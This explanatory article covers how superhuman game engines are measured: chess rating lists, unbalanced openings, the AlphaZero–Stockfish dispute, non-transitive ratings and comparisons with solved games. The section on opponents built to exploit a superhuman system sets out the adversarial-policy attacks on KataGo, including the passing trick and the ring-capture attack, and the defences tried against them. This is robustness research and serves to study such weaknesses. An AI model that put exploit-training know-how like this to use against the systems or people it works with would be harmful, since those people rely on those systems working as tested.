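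Pohl warns that positions can also be too one-sided, so that each engine wins with White and the gap shrinks again. The last row fits this, but the result could partly be chance. In his longer runs of 3,000 games, the lead dropped only from 80 to 75 points as the share of draws fell from 55% to 35%. Switching to unbalanced openings matters a great deal, but the exact degree of imbalance seems to matter much less.

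TCEC has followed the same trend. Two of its Superfinals in 2019 each had 81 draws, the final in late 2023 had 50, and Season 29 had 36. Season 19, played in 2020, shows how the paired games work. *The TCEC19 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a dubious French Defence in games 5 and 6 that White won both times, so each engine scored one point. In games 47 and 48, Stockfish drew with Black from a difficult opening and then won the same opening with White, taking the pair 1.5–0.5. The match was still level at game 51, and Stockfish pulled away as the openings became more unbalanced.

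### Counting pairs instead of games

Two games from the same opening are not independent, and testers get a more precise result by taking this into account. NextChessMove, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish, gives the results of 20,000 games in both forms. The version under test won 8,183, drew 9,557 and lost 2,260. Grouped into 10,000 pairs, the results were:

| Points from the two games | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
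|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 5 | 307 | 3,534 | 6,068 | 86 |

The lead is 106 points whether the games are treated as independent or analyzed in pairs. The margin of error would be about 3.5 points if the games were independent, but it is 2.1 when calculated from the pairs. Reaching that precision with independent games would take 2.7 times as many. The gain comes from openings that are won for White. Each engine wins once, so the pair is always tied, but the two results look like noise when the games are treated separately.

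Pohl also offers a tool that counts each pair of games as a single win, draw or loss, so 1.5–0.5 is worth as much as 2–0. Under this scoring, the lead in the same 20,000 games rises from 106 points to 232, but the result is no clearer, because the margin of error grows by a larger factor, from 2.1 points to 5.7. The change is one of units, like switching from the chance of winning a game of tennis to the chance of winning a set.

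Some testers think the openings have become too lopsided. One of them ran two copies of Stockfish against each other and let one search twice as many positions per move. The stronger copy still lost 122 of 1,000 games, and the tester concluded that about a quarter of the openings were too unbalanced for even this advantage to decide a pair of games with colours swapped. Such openings waste computing time, though they don't favour either engine.

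Another risk is that a patch helps only in unbalanced positions. Stockfish's maintainer, quoted in *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, called the switch to unbalanced openings successful overall, but mentioned a case where the measured gain differed considerably between balanced and unbalanced openings.

### AlphaZero and the argument over conditions

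The best-known match between superhuman engines started a dispute about what counts as a fair test. In December 2017, DeepMind announced that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 and drawing 72. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

Critics, including Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to the conditions. Each side had a fixed one minute per move, so Stockfish couldn't save time on easy moves and spend it on hard ones, as it was designed to do. It had one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined, which was very little for 64 search threads. The version of Stockfish was also about a year old.

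DeepMind answered most of these points in the full paper of December 2018. The main match gave each side three hours plus 15 seconds a move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores with 32 gigabytes of memory, as in TCEC. AlphaZero's lead fell to 52 Elo points over 1,000 games. It also won matches that started from TCEC openings, and matches against a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

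The drop from 100 points to 52 is probably too large to be chance, and it seems to support the critics. But the share of draws also rose, from 72% to 84%, and slower games between engines tend to produce more draws. AlphaZero won about 26 times as often as it lost in the second match. The smaller lead could reflect fairer treatment of Stockfish, the second ceiling, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the scores. No choice of hardware would have satisfied everyone, because the two programs needed different kinds of chip.

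Later progress is hard to compare with this result. Stockfish 11, released in January 2020, was 150 points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero, according to Stockfish's blog. Subtracting AlphaZero's 52-point lead over that older version doesn't give a valid comparison, because the 150 points come from different opponents, openings and time controls. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could test the two engines in a match.

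### One engine, several ratings

An engine's rating also depends on the list. Stockfish 18 had these three ratings in 2026:

| List | Conditions | Stockfish 18 |
|---|---|---|
| CEGT, February | 10 minutes plus 5 seconds a move | 3612 |
| Pohl, November | 30 minutes plus 5 seconds a move, unbalanced openings | 3875 |
| CCRL, February | Fischer Random chess | 4103 |

The CCRL figure comes from *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026). CEGT rates Stockfish 18 at 3612, but an engine rated 3612 on Pohl's list would score only about 18% against it. Part of the difference between the lists may come from the playing conditions, but much of it is arbitrary. Pohl (2026), in *VLTC Stockfish testing*, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calculates the other ratings from that. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks no realistic human scale exists for engines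 this strong.

That list is still useful for comparing engines. Stockfish 19 is 94 points above Stockfish 16, released just over three years earlier, and the difference would be the same if Pohl had set Stockfish 19 at zero. White won 36.5% of his 27,000 games, and Black won only 39. Because the openings are unbalanced, nearly every game now comes down to whether White can convert an advantage or Black can hold the draw.

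An engine's rating can change even if the engine stays the same. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3816 on CCRL's blitz list in April 2025, according to *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), and 3792 in May 2026, a drop within the margins of error. A much larger drop, of about 120 points, came after CCRL changed the settings of its rating program in January 2024, apparently the assumption about how often equal players draw (*CCRL rating list*, 2024). For engines at the level of strong amateurs, a contributor to *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* found CCRL's ratings perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT's, and attributed the difference to the two groups' different rating programs.

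Tying an engine rating list to human ratings requires games against humans. The testers behind the Swedish list SSDF played several hundred such games in serious tournaments, as they explain in *Who is responsible for "The Swedish Rating List"?*. They still had to lower the list's ratings seven times between 1985 and 2000, by about 280 points in total, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

Shifting every rating by the same amount may not be enough, either. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the top programs' ratings were too high compared with humans' and the bottom programs' were too low. The programs had much the same strengths, such as short-range tactics, so one that was slightly better at these beat the others more heavily than it would have beaten humans. This is self-play bias again, but among separate, similar programs.

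Today's rating lists can be tied to the human scale only through old matches between humans and engines. A contributor to *CCRL scaling versus human player* found Deep Fritz 10, which beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 in 2006, rated 2830 on CCRL's list. But Kramnik had a copy of the program to practise against and could see its opening book during the games, so the match probably understates the engine's strength. According to Stockfish's FAQ, rating an engine on the human scale is now almost impossible, because humans would first have to score at least a handful of wins and draws against it. Humans can score those points in odds games, where the engine starts without a piece, but the rating then depends on how much the missing piece is worth.

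### When one number is not enough

A single scale may not fit the results at all, which is a deeper problem than anchoring, or deciding where the scale starts. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example from an early stage of AlphaGo's development. It involves Zen, an older Go engine, and two partial versions of AlphaGo, one using only the value network, which judges positions, and the other using only the policy network, which suggests moves.

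| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version v. policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

The three programs form a cycle in which each beats the next. No set of three ratings can reproduce this non-transitive result. In the Elo system, the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C, so the gaps around any cycle must cancel out. Here the gaps are 147 points, infinity and 70 points, all in the same direction.

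Elo can give wrong predictions even when no players beat one another in a circle. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time. If A actually wins 80% or 99% of the time, the order of the players is still clear, but the ratings give wrong predictions. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) distinguishes games that are transitive from games that also fit Elo's additive scale.

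When results are non-transitive, ratings also depend on which other programs are in the pool. Suppose three programs play like rock, paper and scissors, each beating one of the others 70% of the time. They all get the same rating. If a second copy of scissors joins the pool, rock ends up 70 points above paper, because rock usually beats the new opponent and paper usually loses to it. With ten copies of scissors, the gap is 218 points, even though paper still beats rock 70% of the time. Engine lists contain many versions and close relatives of the same programs, which is one reason CCRL publishes lists with only the best version of each.

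Multidimensional Elo, which Balduzzi and colleagues proposed in response, produced the last column of the table. In its simplest form, each player i has a rating Ri and two further numbers, xi and yi. The chance that i beats j then depends on:

Ri − Rj + (xi × yj − yi × xj)

The term in brackets changes sign when the players swap places, so their chances of winning still add up to 100%. It can be positive for A against B, B against C and C against A all at once, which an ordinary rating difference can't be. For eight Go programs, the extra numbers cut the overall prediction error from 0.85 to 0.35. Some improvement was inevitable, because the model has up to sixteen more numbers to describe only 28 pairings.

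Nash averaging, their second proposal, prevents extra copies of a program from changing the ratings. It uses a game in which two people each secretly choose a program from the pool, and the two programs then play each other. In equilibrium, each person picks programs at random in proportions that the other can't exploit. A program's rating is its average result against that mixture. In rock-paper-scissors, each program is picked a third of the time, and if there are two copies of scissors, they share that third between them.

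This method has a weakness when one engine beats all the others. The mixture then consists of that engine alone, and every other engine's rating depends on its games against it. If the top engine also wins every game, the ceiling effect returns. The method is also harder to apply to games with more than two players, because computing a Nash equilibrium for them is generally considered intractable. *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) develops equilibrium-based ratings for such games.

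It isn't clear how much of this affects the strongest engines. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. Their proof uses hypothetical players who identify themselves through their early moves, after which one deliberately loses according to a fixed plan. Nobody trying to win would play like that, so the proof doesn't show that good players form long cycles.

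*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) suggests that most games people enjoy have the shape of a spinning top, where height is skill and width is the amount of non-transitivity (cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A). Players of middling skill have many styles that beat one another in such cycles. Near the top, few ways to play well remain, and the better player usually wins. The paper found this shape in nine games. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found it in chess, treating bands of players with similar ratings as the strategies.

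If this hypothesis is right, a single rating should describe the best engines better than it describes average players. Chance is enough to explain the small cycles among TCEC's leading engines, where short matches often give different results from long ones. But the hypothesis is about the general shape of a game, so it doesn't rule out an opponent, perhaps quite a weak one, trained to beat one strong system.

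## Opponents built to exploit a superhuman system

A rating measures a system's average strength against a field of opponents, so it can hide a disastrous result against one of them. An engine that scores 99% against each of 99 opponents and 3% against the hundredth still averages about 98%. Its worst-case strength is its score against the opponent best suited to beat it. Here that is at most 3%, since an opponent outside the field might do even better against it.

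When humans can't beat an engine in normal play, their games don't show whether another opponent could exploit it. In Go, researchers found such an opponent by training a program specifically for that purpose.

### Defining exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The game's value, v, is the average result a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. If u(s, t) is a player's average result with strategy s against strategy t, then:

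Exploitability of s = v − (the lowest u(s, t) over all opposing strategies t)

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, then v is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%. The player therefore loses 0.25 a round on average. No other reply does better, so the exploitability is 0.25. It would be 1 if the player always chose rock, and 0 if the player chose all three equally often.

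Average results can rank these strategies in the opposite order. If 60% of opponents always play scissors, 20% always play rock and 20% always play paper, then on average a player who always chooses rock gains 0.4 a round and the unexploitable player gains nothing.

In Go, if a win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and the players draw lots for colours, the value of the game is 0.5. An opponent that wins 97% of its games against an engine therefore shows that the engine's exploitability is at least 0.97 − 0.5 = 0.47. Computers can calculate exploitability exactly in some small games, including the form of poker that researchers have solved, but not in Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions.

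Knowing an engine's exact exploitability would also be of limited use. With perfect play, one colour wins at Go. If an engine always answers the same position with the same move, a perfect opponent needs only one line of play in which the engine throws away that win, and can repeat it for ever. The engine's exploitability is therefore either 0 or the full 0.5, and it is probably not 0 for any existing engine. Engines differ in how hard the losing line is to find, so the effort an attack takes matters as much as its win rate.

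### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They could run the network on any position but couldn't see its weights. Their program, the adversary, trained by playing a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, then versions with more and more search.

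The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules used. The team then barred KataGo from passing early. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, so the team trained another one.

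The new adversary used about 14% of KataGo's training compute and found a different weakness. Visits are the positions KataGo examines before each move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer.

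A 97.3% score against KataGo puts the adversary 623 points above it by the rating formula. Yet the adversary loses to ordinary amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. The team looked for this kind of non-transitive result because a program that was simply better at Go could also beat KataGo without revealing any special weakness.

### Rings of stones

A group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are the empty points next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a connected ring of stones around a smaller group. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe while the adversary surrounds it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the ring is captured.

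David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passed information mainly between neighbouring points, so the network could count a chain's liberties by adding each stone's liberties to a running total and passing it along. This gives the right answer on a chain that branches but never loops, but on a ring the total can go round more than once and include the same liberties two or three times.

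In Wu's tests, the misjudgement disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the inner group stayed surrounded. He guessed that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so KataGo was unlikely to learn a better method by playing itself. He was more than 70% confident in the general idea.

People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. *Human games* includes his win against KataGo at 100,000 visits a move.

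A handicap measures an engine's lead only if the opponent is playing normal Go. Pelrine won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, while Shin Jin-seo received two stones from KataGo and still lost one game in three. If both handicaps measured strength, Pelrine would be eleven stones stronger than Shin, which is absurd.

Other engines have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but a weak amateur playing normally would win almost no games against either program. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero without computer assistance.

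### Defences and new attacks

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the latest network at only 32 visits. After further training against the newer networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each one. In the first, KataGo's developers had continued to add ring positions to its training. In the second, the researchers trained a network through nine rounds of attack and defence. In the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant points on the board directly.

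| Defended system | Attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
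| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last percentage is so high because the transformer program had little training and the figure includes the training of the original adversary. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops it from recapturing.

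The transformer result counts against part of Wu's explanation, since a network that doesn't rely on passing information between neighbours made the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that training is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may rarely meet an opponent that exploits the error.

With the nine-round defence, the network lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against. The defence also seems to have made the network weaker at normal Go. The undefended network it started from beat it in 66% of games with equal search, a gap of about 115 rating points.

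Extra search protects against some attacks much better than others. The separate attacker's win rate fell from 81% when the defender searched 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, so the defender gained about 270 rating points per doubling of search. According to an estimate on KataGo's training site, doubling an engine's speed adds 150 to 250 points in ordinary play. Against the ring attack on the May 2024 network, each doubling of search added only about 37 points. The comparison is rough because ordinary gains from search shrink at high visit counts, but a practical amount of extra search clearly doesn't fix this error.

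### KataGo since 2024

In a 2025 conference paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues reported a network that combines the older design with transformer layers. The network cut the original adversary's "attack probability" from 70.44% to 23.91%. They measured this on 24 games that Wang's team had supplied, not against an attacker trained on the new network. KataGo's own defence had done even better on that kind of test before the retrained adversary won 47% of games against it.

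Wu said in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the problem unsolved because rings can vary in size, liberties and the fights around them, and some combinations will fool the network however many examples the developers add.

KataGo has since added support for transformer networks, in July 2026, and its training run began switching to them in August. KataGo's site describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, and in September it reported that fixing a training problem should make them stronger still. No attack on these networks seems to have been published, so their worst-case strength is unknown. The site's ratings come from more than two million games, but all are between KataGo networks, none of which was trained to exploit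 another.

### Is such a system superhuman?

*There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* bases the claim in its title on the fact that strong human players can beat the best engines. *Beyond the Board*, the attackers' account of their later work, calls the engines "supposedly superhuman".

One critic objected that the humans were only carrying out a strategy that a computer had found using 7 to 14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The critic argued that someone with a perfect simulation of Magnus Carlsen and millions of practice games against it could probably find a way to beat him too, and that it would be debatable whether that person had really beaten Carlsen. Another reader replied that anyone facing Carlsen would study his games with a computer anyway, and would happily play any refutation it found.

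The reply is good in Pelrine's case, because he chose his own moves and preparing for a particular opponent is a normal part of chess and Go. But Carlsen would change his play after a few such losses, whereas a frozen network keeps making the same mistake. The attack therefore shows that the network misjudges rings and cannot learn from defeat.

If "superhuman" means scoring better than the best humans against real opponents, KataGo qualified in 2022. Professionals and enthusiasts had used it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses. This measurement has to specify the mix of opponents because the result depends on it. If an engine wins 99% of its normal games, but one opponent in ten learns the ring attack and beats it 90% of the time, its overall score drops to about 90%.

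The stricter definition concerns positions that an adversary chooses. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if letting a person of ordinary skill make some of its decisions would not substantially and consistently improve its results, even if an all-knowing observer chose when the person took over. The person gets no hindsight. None of the Go systems they tested meets this definition, because an amateur could save the ring of stones almost every time by capturing the small group inside it.

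This standard is demanding because it compares the machine's worst games with a human's normal ones. Nobody has trained an attacker on millions of games against a professional whose play stayed fixed, so a human's worst case is unknown.

To measure worst-case strength, testers need to state what access the attacker had, how much computation it used, how much the defender searched and whether the defender could learn between games. It would also help to report the weakest player who regularly beats the system and the strongest player it regularly beats. For most engines these two players would be close in strength, but in 2022 KataGo regularly beat the world's best professionals and regularly lost to the adversary, which loses to amateurs.

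### Looking for weaknesses

Training an exploiter is the most thorough method so far, but it takes a lot of computing. The ring attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one data-centre graphics card. The attack that training finds can also depend on where it starts. The researchers found the gift attack by returning to an early version of their adversary, from before it had learned to build rings, and training it in a new direction.

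*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute and needs no training. It searches for varied situations in which a system plays badly.

Testers can also choose unusual positions themselves. Wu tried KataGo on a famous Go problem from the early 1700s, in which one side has a huge group that looks ready for capture but isn't. He says a normally trained engine is "basically hopeless" on this problem, and he had to train a version of KataGo on that position before it produced useful analysis.

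Some tests can find errors without an opponent or a known answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) changes a chess position in ways that keep its true value the same or alter it in a known way, then compares a language model's evaluations before and after the change. If the two evaluations don't match or differ as the true values do, at least one must be wrong. The same test would work on an engine stronger than any human.

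Repeated play against one fixed system lets humans find weaknesses by trial and error. Before the ring attack, players could beat some bots by replaying a game the bot had already lost, or by using the flying knife opening, which Shin also played in Seoul. *Adversarial policies in Go* describes a professional, Ryan Li, beating the transformer program with a pattern that had caused problems for earlier engines. He agreed to avoid it in the rematch and lost. A tester measuring average strength would vary the openings to stop players from repeating whatever works, but a tester looking for weaknesses should let them.

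A successful attack proves that a system is at least that exploitable and that beating it takes no more resources than the attacker used, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the system is safe or that beating it would take a lot of resources. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers trained in rounds five, six and eight did relatively badly, which made those versions of the defender look more secure. The final attacker then beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that these defenders had been no more robust than the final one, and that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

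## Measuring the distance to perfect play

Ratings, handicaps and attacks all need an opponent, but a comparison with perfect play needs only the true value of each position, which is the result if neither side makes a mistake from there. In chess that value is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) defines an error as a move that makes the value worse for the player who chose it. By this definition a slow win is as good as a fast one, and a player whose position is already lost cannot make an error.

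Match results can reveal errors even when nobody knows the true value of the starting position. With perfect play from a fixed position, either the same colour wins every game or every game is drawn, as Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*. Any other pattern of results proves that at least one player made a mistake. The table applies this test to AlphaZero's 100-game matches in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

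| Game and opponent | White won | Drawn | Black won | Games with an error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 25 | 72 | 3 | 28 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess), Elmo | 46 | 2 | 52 | 48 |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero after 3 days | 52 | 0 | 48 | 48 |

Whichever colour wins at Go with perfect play, at least 48 of those games contain a move that threw the win away. The true number could be much higher, because two errors in one game can cancel out. Testers need positions with known values to find the errors.

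### Solved games

Researchers distinguish three levels of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution gives only the result of perfect play. A weak solution adds a strategy that achieves this result from the starting position, and a strong solution covers every position that can arise. In Connect Four, where the first player wins with perfect play, a computer can calculate the value of any position and use it to grade every move.

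Checkers is roughly a million times more complex, with about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that it is a draw, after work that began in 1989. Some of their programs worked backwards, finding the value of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, producing a database of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forwards from the start until their lines of play reached the database. To prove that a side can draw, the search needs only one good move for that side at each turn, but it must answer every move by the opponent.

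The forward search examined roughly 10^14 positions, about one in five million of those possible. The resulting strategy never loses, but if the opponent blunders, the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win. A weak solution like this therefore can't grade most of the moves in real games. *Othello Is Solved* (2023) also gives a weak solution. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (2024) proposes a solution between weak and strong, which gives exact values for the positions that can arise when one side plays perfectly and the other plays anything.

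Poker needs a different measure because players hide their cards and have to vary their play at random, so a single move often can't be called right or wrong. Researchers instead calculate a strategy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible counter-strategy would win from it. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta did this for Cepheus, their program for heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Cepheus had trained by playing itself and shifting towards the choices that would have done better. Its exploitability was just under a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folded every hand would lose over 700 times as much.

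Bowling's team called the game "essentially" solved because the loss was too small for anyone to detect by playing. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. With a standard deviation of about five big blinds a hand, the standard error of their average result would still be 0.64 thousandths of a big blind.

### Chess engines against tablebases

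Chess is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the value of every position with only a few pieces left. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for seven pieces. To score an engine, testers give it a position, look up the value before and after its move, and count a mistake if the move turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss.

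Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero on all the non-trivial positions with three or four pieces. These are its combined results on the six four-piece endings, which contain 20.6 million positions:

| Leela's network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training, rated 1717 | 10% | 0.83% |
| Fully trained, rated 3062 | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

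With a fully trained network and a little search, Leela made one mistake in about 29,000 positions. It made no mistakes in positions with three pieces. The remaining mistakes came in positions where the win takes a long time, or where a wrong move in a drawn position takes a long time to lose. In one of them, two king moves win and a third only draws. Leela selected the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations.

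These figures count every legal position once, including many that no sensible game would reach, so they don't give an error rate for real play. The choice of endings can also change which engine looks better. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared the two engines without search, with Stockfish's strength setting reduced to 2850. Stockfish made fewer mistakes in three-piece endings and in most of the five-piece ones, while Leela made fewer in most of the four-piece ones.

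Four pieces is also far fewer than the 32 at the start of a game. People can badly misjudge an engine before its game is solved. When researchers solved the African board game awari in 2002, they found that two top programs, which experts had assumed were almost perfect, had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

### KataGo's endgames

Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up as the game goes on. But some late positions break into separate small battles, and an exact solver can work out each one and combine the results. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo. They began with 22 problems from a mathematics book, each of which White wins by half a point with perfect play. They then made easier positions by playing some problems out or removing parts of the board.

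| Positions | Number | Correct without search | Correct with 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58% | 74% |
| Same problems, redrawn for the solver | 22 | 62% | 77% |
| Perfect games played from nine problems | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The easier positions often have four to ten winning moves, whereas the original problems have one or two. KataGo played out 120 positions from the third group as White against the solver. Haque, Husna and colleagues report that KataGo won 109 and lost 11, while the solver won all 120 when it played White.

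More search didn't reliably help. As Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 visits to 102,400, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one original problem, only one move wins, and KataGo hadn't chosen it after more than 200,000 visits. It gave White about a one-in-three chance of winning in a position where White can force a win.

Most of the mistakes described involve judging which of several small gains is worth most. KataGo has trouble with long corridors of similar value and often captures a stone when another move is worth slightly more. In these problems a one-point mistake loses the game, because White's margin is only half a point. With a five-point lead, the same move would not count as an error by the strict definition. KataGo's failure on a quarter of the original problems therefore doesn't show how often it makes losing mistakes in ordinary games, but it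 does prove that a superhuman engine can misplay positions that mathematicians have worked out by hand.

### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp, two games for which they had exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top left corner loses.

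They trained some programs in the usual way, by self-play, and others with extra hints from the solver about which moves were best. Each program then played 60 full games against itself and chose moves in a few dozen random positions.

| Game | Training | Best moves in full games | Best moves in random positions | Full games without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Self-play | 79% | 59% | 0 |
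| Connect Four | With hints | 85% | 77% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Self-play | 61% | 50% | 0 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With hints | 95% | 100% | 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Self-play | 47% | 40% | 0 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With hints | 100% | 83% | 60 |

In Chomp, the solver grades only winning positions, so every miss turns a win into a loss. The self-play programs got the first move wrong in all 120 games on these two boards, and played reliably only once the board had shrunk. With hints, the program for the larger board played perfectly from the starting position but missed the winning move in one random position in six. It had in effect learned something close to a weak solution, but not a strong one.

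The Connect Four figures make the programs look worse than they were, because the solver also counts a slower win or a quicker loss as a miss. In one self-play game that Kong and colleagues print move by move, eight of the first 32 moves were misses, but only five changed the result. The most serious was the first move, which turned a win into a loss because the program played near the edge instead of in the centre.

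Self-play training can miss errors like these. In Connect Four, the player in a theoretically lost position went on to win 14% of the time, because the opponent then made a mistake too. Training on those wins teaches the program to rate lost positions as good.

But the study is weaker evidence about superhuman systems than its framing suggests. The self-play programs trained on at most 14,000 games, and Kong and colleagues report no matches against humans or other programs. KataGo and Leela are better examples because their strength is well established and they still make mistakes.

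### When another engine has to judge

In the opening and middle of a chess game, nobody knows the true values of positions, so testers estimate them with a strong engine. The engine evaluates the best move it can find and the move played, and the difference is the player's loss. Testers traditionally measure this loss in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and average it over all the player's moves to get the average centipawn loss.

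Ismail (2022), in *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge*, measures the loss in expected points instead:

Loss = expected score after the judge's best move − expected score after the move played

A player's game point loss is the sum of their losses. The raw Game Intelligence score is the player's result minus this sum. Ismail then rescales the score so that the human average is 100 with a standard deviation of 15.

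Suppose a player makes three moves, with these invented evaluations:

| Position | Best move | Move played | Loss in pawns | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.0 pawns, 0.50 points | −0.5 pawns, 0.42 points | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| Slightly better | +0.4 pawns, 0.56 points | +0.4 pawns, 0.56 points | 0 | 0 |
| Winning easily | +8.0 pawns, 0.99 points | +5.0 pawns, 0.98 points | 3.0 | 0.01 |

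The average loss is 117 centipawns, and 86% of it comes from the last move, which hardly matters. That move accounts for only 11% of the loss in expected points. If the player wins, the raw Game Intelligence score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. A perfect judge would probably record no errors, since the first position is likely to be drawn after either move and the last is won after either.

Expected points reduce the problem of harmless inaccuracies but don't remove it. A winning player may sensibly choose a simple move over the one the judge rates highest, and would still get a lower score for it. Shin Jin-seo made this kind of choice against KataGo when he gave up points to keep his lead safe.

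A more serious problem is that the engine scoring the moves has to be stronger than the player. Ismail scored more than 1.5 billion chess moves, including over 200 million from games between engines. The best version of Stockfish had an average game point loss of −0.29, Houdini −0.28 and Komodo −0.20. A true loss can't be negative, because no move improves on perfect play. A negative loss appears when the scoring engine rates the position after a move higher than it had rated its own best move. Ismail concludes that the top engines were better than the engines scoring them. If so, their scores can't show how far any of them is from perfect play.

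Playing well is different from agreeing with the engine that judges the moves, even if that engine is good. In world championship games, Magnus Carlsen's average loss was 0.41 points and Viswanathan Anand's was 0.40, yet Carlsen has the higher Game Intelligence score, 161 to 159. Ismail attributes this to Carlsen provoking more mistakes. Top players also memorise the opening moves an engine rates highest, which lowers their average loss but often leads to draws. Game Intelligence allows for this by including the result, but this makes the score depend on the opponent again, which a comparison with perfect play was supposed to avoid.

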